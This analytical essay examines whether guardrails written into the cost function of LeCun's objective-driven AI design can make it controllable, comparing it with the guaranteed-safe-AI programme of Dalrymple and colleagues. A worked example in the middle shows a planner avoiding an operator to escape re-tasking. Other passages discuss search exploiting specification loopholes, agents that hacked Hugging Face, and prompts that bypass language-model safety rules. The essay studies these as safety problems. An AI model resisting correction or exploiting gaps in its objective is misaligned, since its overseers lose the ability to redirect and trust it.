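The *intrinsic costs* $IC_i$ are fixed functions for basic drives, such as avoiding violent impacts or an empty battery. The trainable costs $TC_j$, together called the *critic*, estimate future intrinsic costs or measure progress towards a subgoal. A module called the *configurator* sets the weights *u* and *v* for each task.

The safety argument that LeCun has built on this design has four steps:

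1. The objective is an explicit part of the system, separate from what the agent has learned about the world.
2. People can therefore inspect it and change it.
3. The agent acts by searching for actions that score well on that objective.
4. Guardrails added to the objective will therefore constrain what the agent does.

LeCun (2024) aims for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In *World Models*, slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) adds guardrail costs at each simulated step to a task cost at the end. AMI Labs likewise promises on its website planning "subject to safety guardrails". According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun argued in October that nobody can make sure a system acts safely unless the system can predict the results of its actions. That seems right, but the system's objective must also count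 the harmful results as harmful.

LeCun supports the argument partly by comparing guardrails to animal instincts, in a post described in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His examples range from simple rules, such as "Don't run people over", to broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans. Robotics experiments support simple rules, such as keeping a gripper below a set height, but they don't show how to write empathy as a cost function. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

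### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a quantitative guarantee as well as a guardrail. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

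They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5 for world models. Verifiers range from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A planner that tries a few thousand plans in a learned latent model would rank near the bottom of both scales.

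The model's accuracy also limits how far a proof can be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability for that hour is only 70%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 3.6 million.

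Critics may object that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate enough models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form nobody can audit.

The proposal is still mostly a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable world models as a vision and cites separate supporting results, such as work on models with measurable abstraction error. Proof-writing may no longer be the main obstacle, which would leave the world model and the specification as the harder parts. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports LeCun's remark that AI can already prove theorems but robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do.

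### A readable formula over unreadable features

One planner in LeCun's April slides, DINO-WM, scores a plan by the distance between its predicted final state and a target image, measured in the features of a vision network. The formula is easy to read, but the features have no names, so reading it doesn't show whether knocking over a vase would increase the distance. A defender of replaceable objectives can fairly reply that a trained policy's objective is even harder to find, and that engineers can test a replaceable one on pictures before the robot moves, although such tests cover only the accidents someone thought to picture.

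The features may also leave out something a guardrail needs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a good representation drops unpredictable details, much as the gas laws ignore individual molecules. But some of those details matter for safety. A robot has reason to leave extra room around a child because the child's next step is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues would model a person as a set of possible behaviours and check the specification against all of them. LeCun's world model can also represent several possible futures, but a guardrail would have to check the dangerous ones as well as the likely ones.

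The effect of a guardrail can change even if its formula stays fixed, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model, which may keep learning. For example, engineers might limit a feature that rises when a person is near. After more training, that feature might respond to something else, and the guardrail would no longer protect people. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but it also stops the agent from learning to recognize new hazards.

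### Skills that bypass the cost

The third step of the argument fails whenever the agent acts without searching. Because planning is slow, LeCun's agent can train a policy to imitate its own plans, and that policy acts without using the world model or the cost function. If someone later adds a rule against swinging a knife near people, the agent's planner can apply it at once, but the policies it has already trained for kitchen tasks will not change until they are retrained.

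LeCun also suggests using the policy only to propose a first plan, which the planner then improves. The planner would again apply the new rule to every decision, but it would have to run a search each time. Another remedy would be a safety filter on the policy's output.

The critic can also become outdated, like any learned value function. LeCun's design makes this easier to fix because its memory stores past states. Software could compute the new guardrail's cost for those states and retrain the critic without collecting new experience, provided the states contain what the guardrail measures.

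### Stronger search and incomplete objectives

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes and poor oversight. If he is right, the incident shows a weakness in his argument, because an agent that faithfully pursues its stated objective will use any harmful shortcut that the objective and its guardrails fail to rule out. In a harmless example, the simulated walker fell over after researchers replaced its whole reward with one for height.

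Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measure that tracks safety in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimizes for that measure (*Goodhart's law*). Stronger search makes this worse. If one in 10,000 random plans exploits a loophole and scores better than any proper plan, a planner that picks the best of 100 independent plans will choose a loophole about 1% of the time. With 4,500 plans the chance is 36%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.9%.

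The proposed remedy is a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. Suppose 500 in every 10,000 plans do the task properly, and the planner takes the first plan that meets the specification. It will choose a loophole only about 0.2% of the time, no matter how many plans it could have tried. The drawback is that it may settle for a slow or wasteful plan.

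The case for formal guarantees also relies on an analogy with bridge engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But a planner, unlike a bridge, can search for gaps in its engineer's calculations.

### When a planner would avoid a new objective

LeCun's planner adds up its present cost, *C*(*s*), over all the states it predicts, including those that come after someone replaces that cost. This may give the planner a reason to avoid the replacement, depending on what it predicts.

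Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second a parcel is undelivered. The direct route takes 30 seconds but passes an operator, who will stop the robot after 20 seconds and give it another job. A side corridor avoids the operator and takes 35 seconds.

| What the planner counts | Horizon | Direct route | Side corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plan, with no interruption | 60 s | 30 | 35 |
| The interruption, at the old cost | 30 s | 30 | 30 |
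| The interruption, at the old cost | 60 s | 60 | 35 |
| The interruption, then the new job's cost (here zero) | 60 s | 20 | 35 |
| The interruption, plus 10 points of compensation | 60 s | 30 | 35 |

Ordinary MPC matches the first row, because the planner assumes that it will carry out its whole plan and so has no reason to avoid the operator. It also has no reason to do so if none of its actions can affect the change, or if the new job would still get the parcel delivered on time. In the second row, the horizon is too short for the detour to be worthwhile.

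The third row is the dangerous case, and it requires a model that predicts the interruption, an action that prevents it, and a horizon long enough to include the loss. The robot doesn't need self-awareness or a desire to survive. A world model could learn the pattern from recordings in which parcels stop moving whenever an operator steps in. A critic trained on the same recordings could lead the robot to prevent interruptions even with a short horizon, by assigning high costs to states near operators.

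LeCun's guardrail for subservience could penalize the robot for avoiding people who want to stop it. The penalty would have to exceed 25 points here, and 565 points with a ten-minute horizon. A hard constraint would remove the need to set a large enough penalty, but the model would still have to recognize every form of avoidance. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that an AI could advance its goal by persuading a person to act, without defeating any technical defence.

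Changing how the planner scores the interruption creates other problems. If the planner switches to the new job's cost, as in the fourth row, an easy new job gives the robot a reason to seek out the operator. Compensation, in the fifth row, adds the 10 points that the robot would have incurred by continuing on the direct route. This removes the reason to avoid or seek the change, but it also removes any reason to protect the operator's ability to make it. The robot would not accept even one point of cost to repair the radio that receives new jobs.

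Dalrymple and colleagues discuss another approach, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the AI and a person share a reward function that only the person knows. A correction then gives the AI information about its goal instead of replacing that goal, so the AI has a reason to accept the correction. That reason weakens if the AI becomes confident that it already knows the goal.

All of this follows from the formulas. It has not occurred in the robot experiments, where planners typically look only seconds ahead and don't model anyone changing their objective, so those experiments can't establish how a more capable planner would behave.

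### Who may change the objective

Anyone who can add a guardrail to an editable objective may also be able to delete one. LeCun addresses this by making the intrinsic cost immutable, so that neither learning nor "external modifications" can change it. This protects good guardrails but also makes mistaken ones hard to correct. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that people can then change the agent's motivations only through the configurator. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his design.

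A fixed guardrail offers little protection if its weight can change, because at a low enough weight the robot will accept the penalty for violating it to save time. LeCun warns that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. Setting a minimum weight for each guardrail would help, as would making the most important ones hard constraints.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation. They also describe hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Together, these ideas suggest a system in which users could change tasks and tighten limits, but only a manufacturer or regulator could relax a guardrail. Some process plants already restrict their operators in a similar way.

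### Values trained into the weights

On a rival view, values trained into a policy are more durable because they aren't written in a formula that a user could edit. They may also cover situations that nobody thought to write down.

Users may not need to edit an AI system's objective to make it unsafe. According to 金融界, LeCun said in Seoul that carefully worded prompts can get language models past their safety rules, and that fine-tuning alone does not reliably prevent this. Anyone who has a policy's weights can also train it on a different reward. A planner with locked guardrails prevents users from bypassing its rules through prompts, unless a language model writes its cost functions, in which case a prompt can still affect the objective.

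The closest experimental comparison is Huang, Chang and colleagues' sponge test, where retrained policies often hit unfamiliar obstacles without a safety filter and never did with one. This result favours explicit limits for one simple geometric rule but provides little evidence about honesty or empathy, and nobody in that study tried to remove either safeguard. A direct test would give the same people equal access, time and computing power to try to disable a planner's guardrails and a policy's trained values, and measure how often they succeeded with each.
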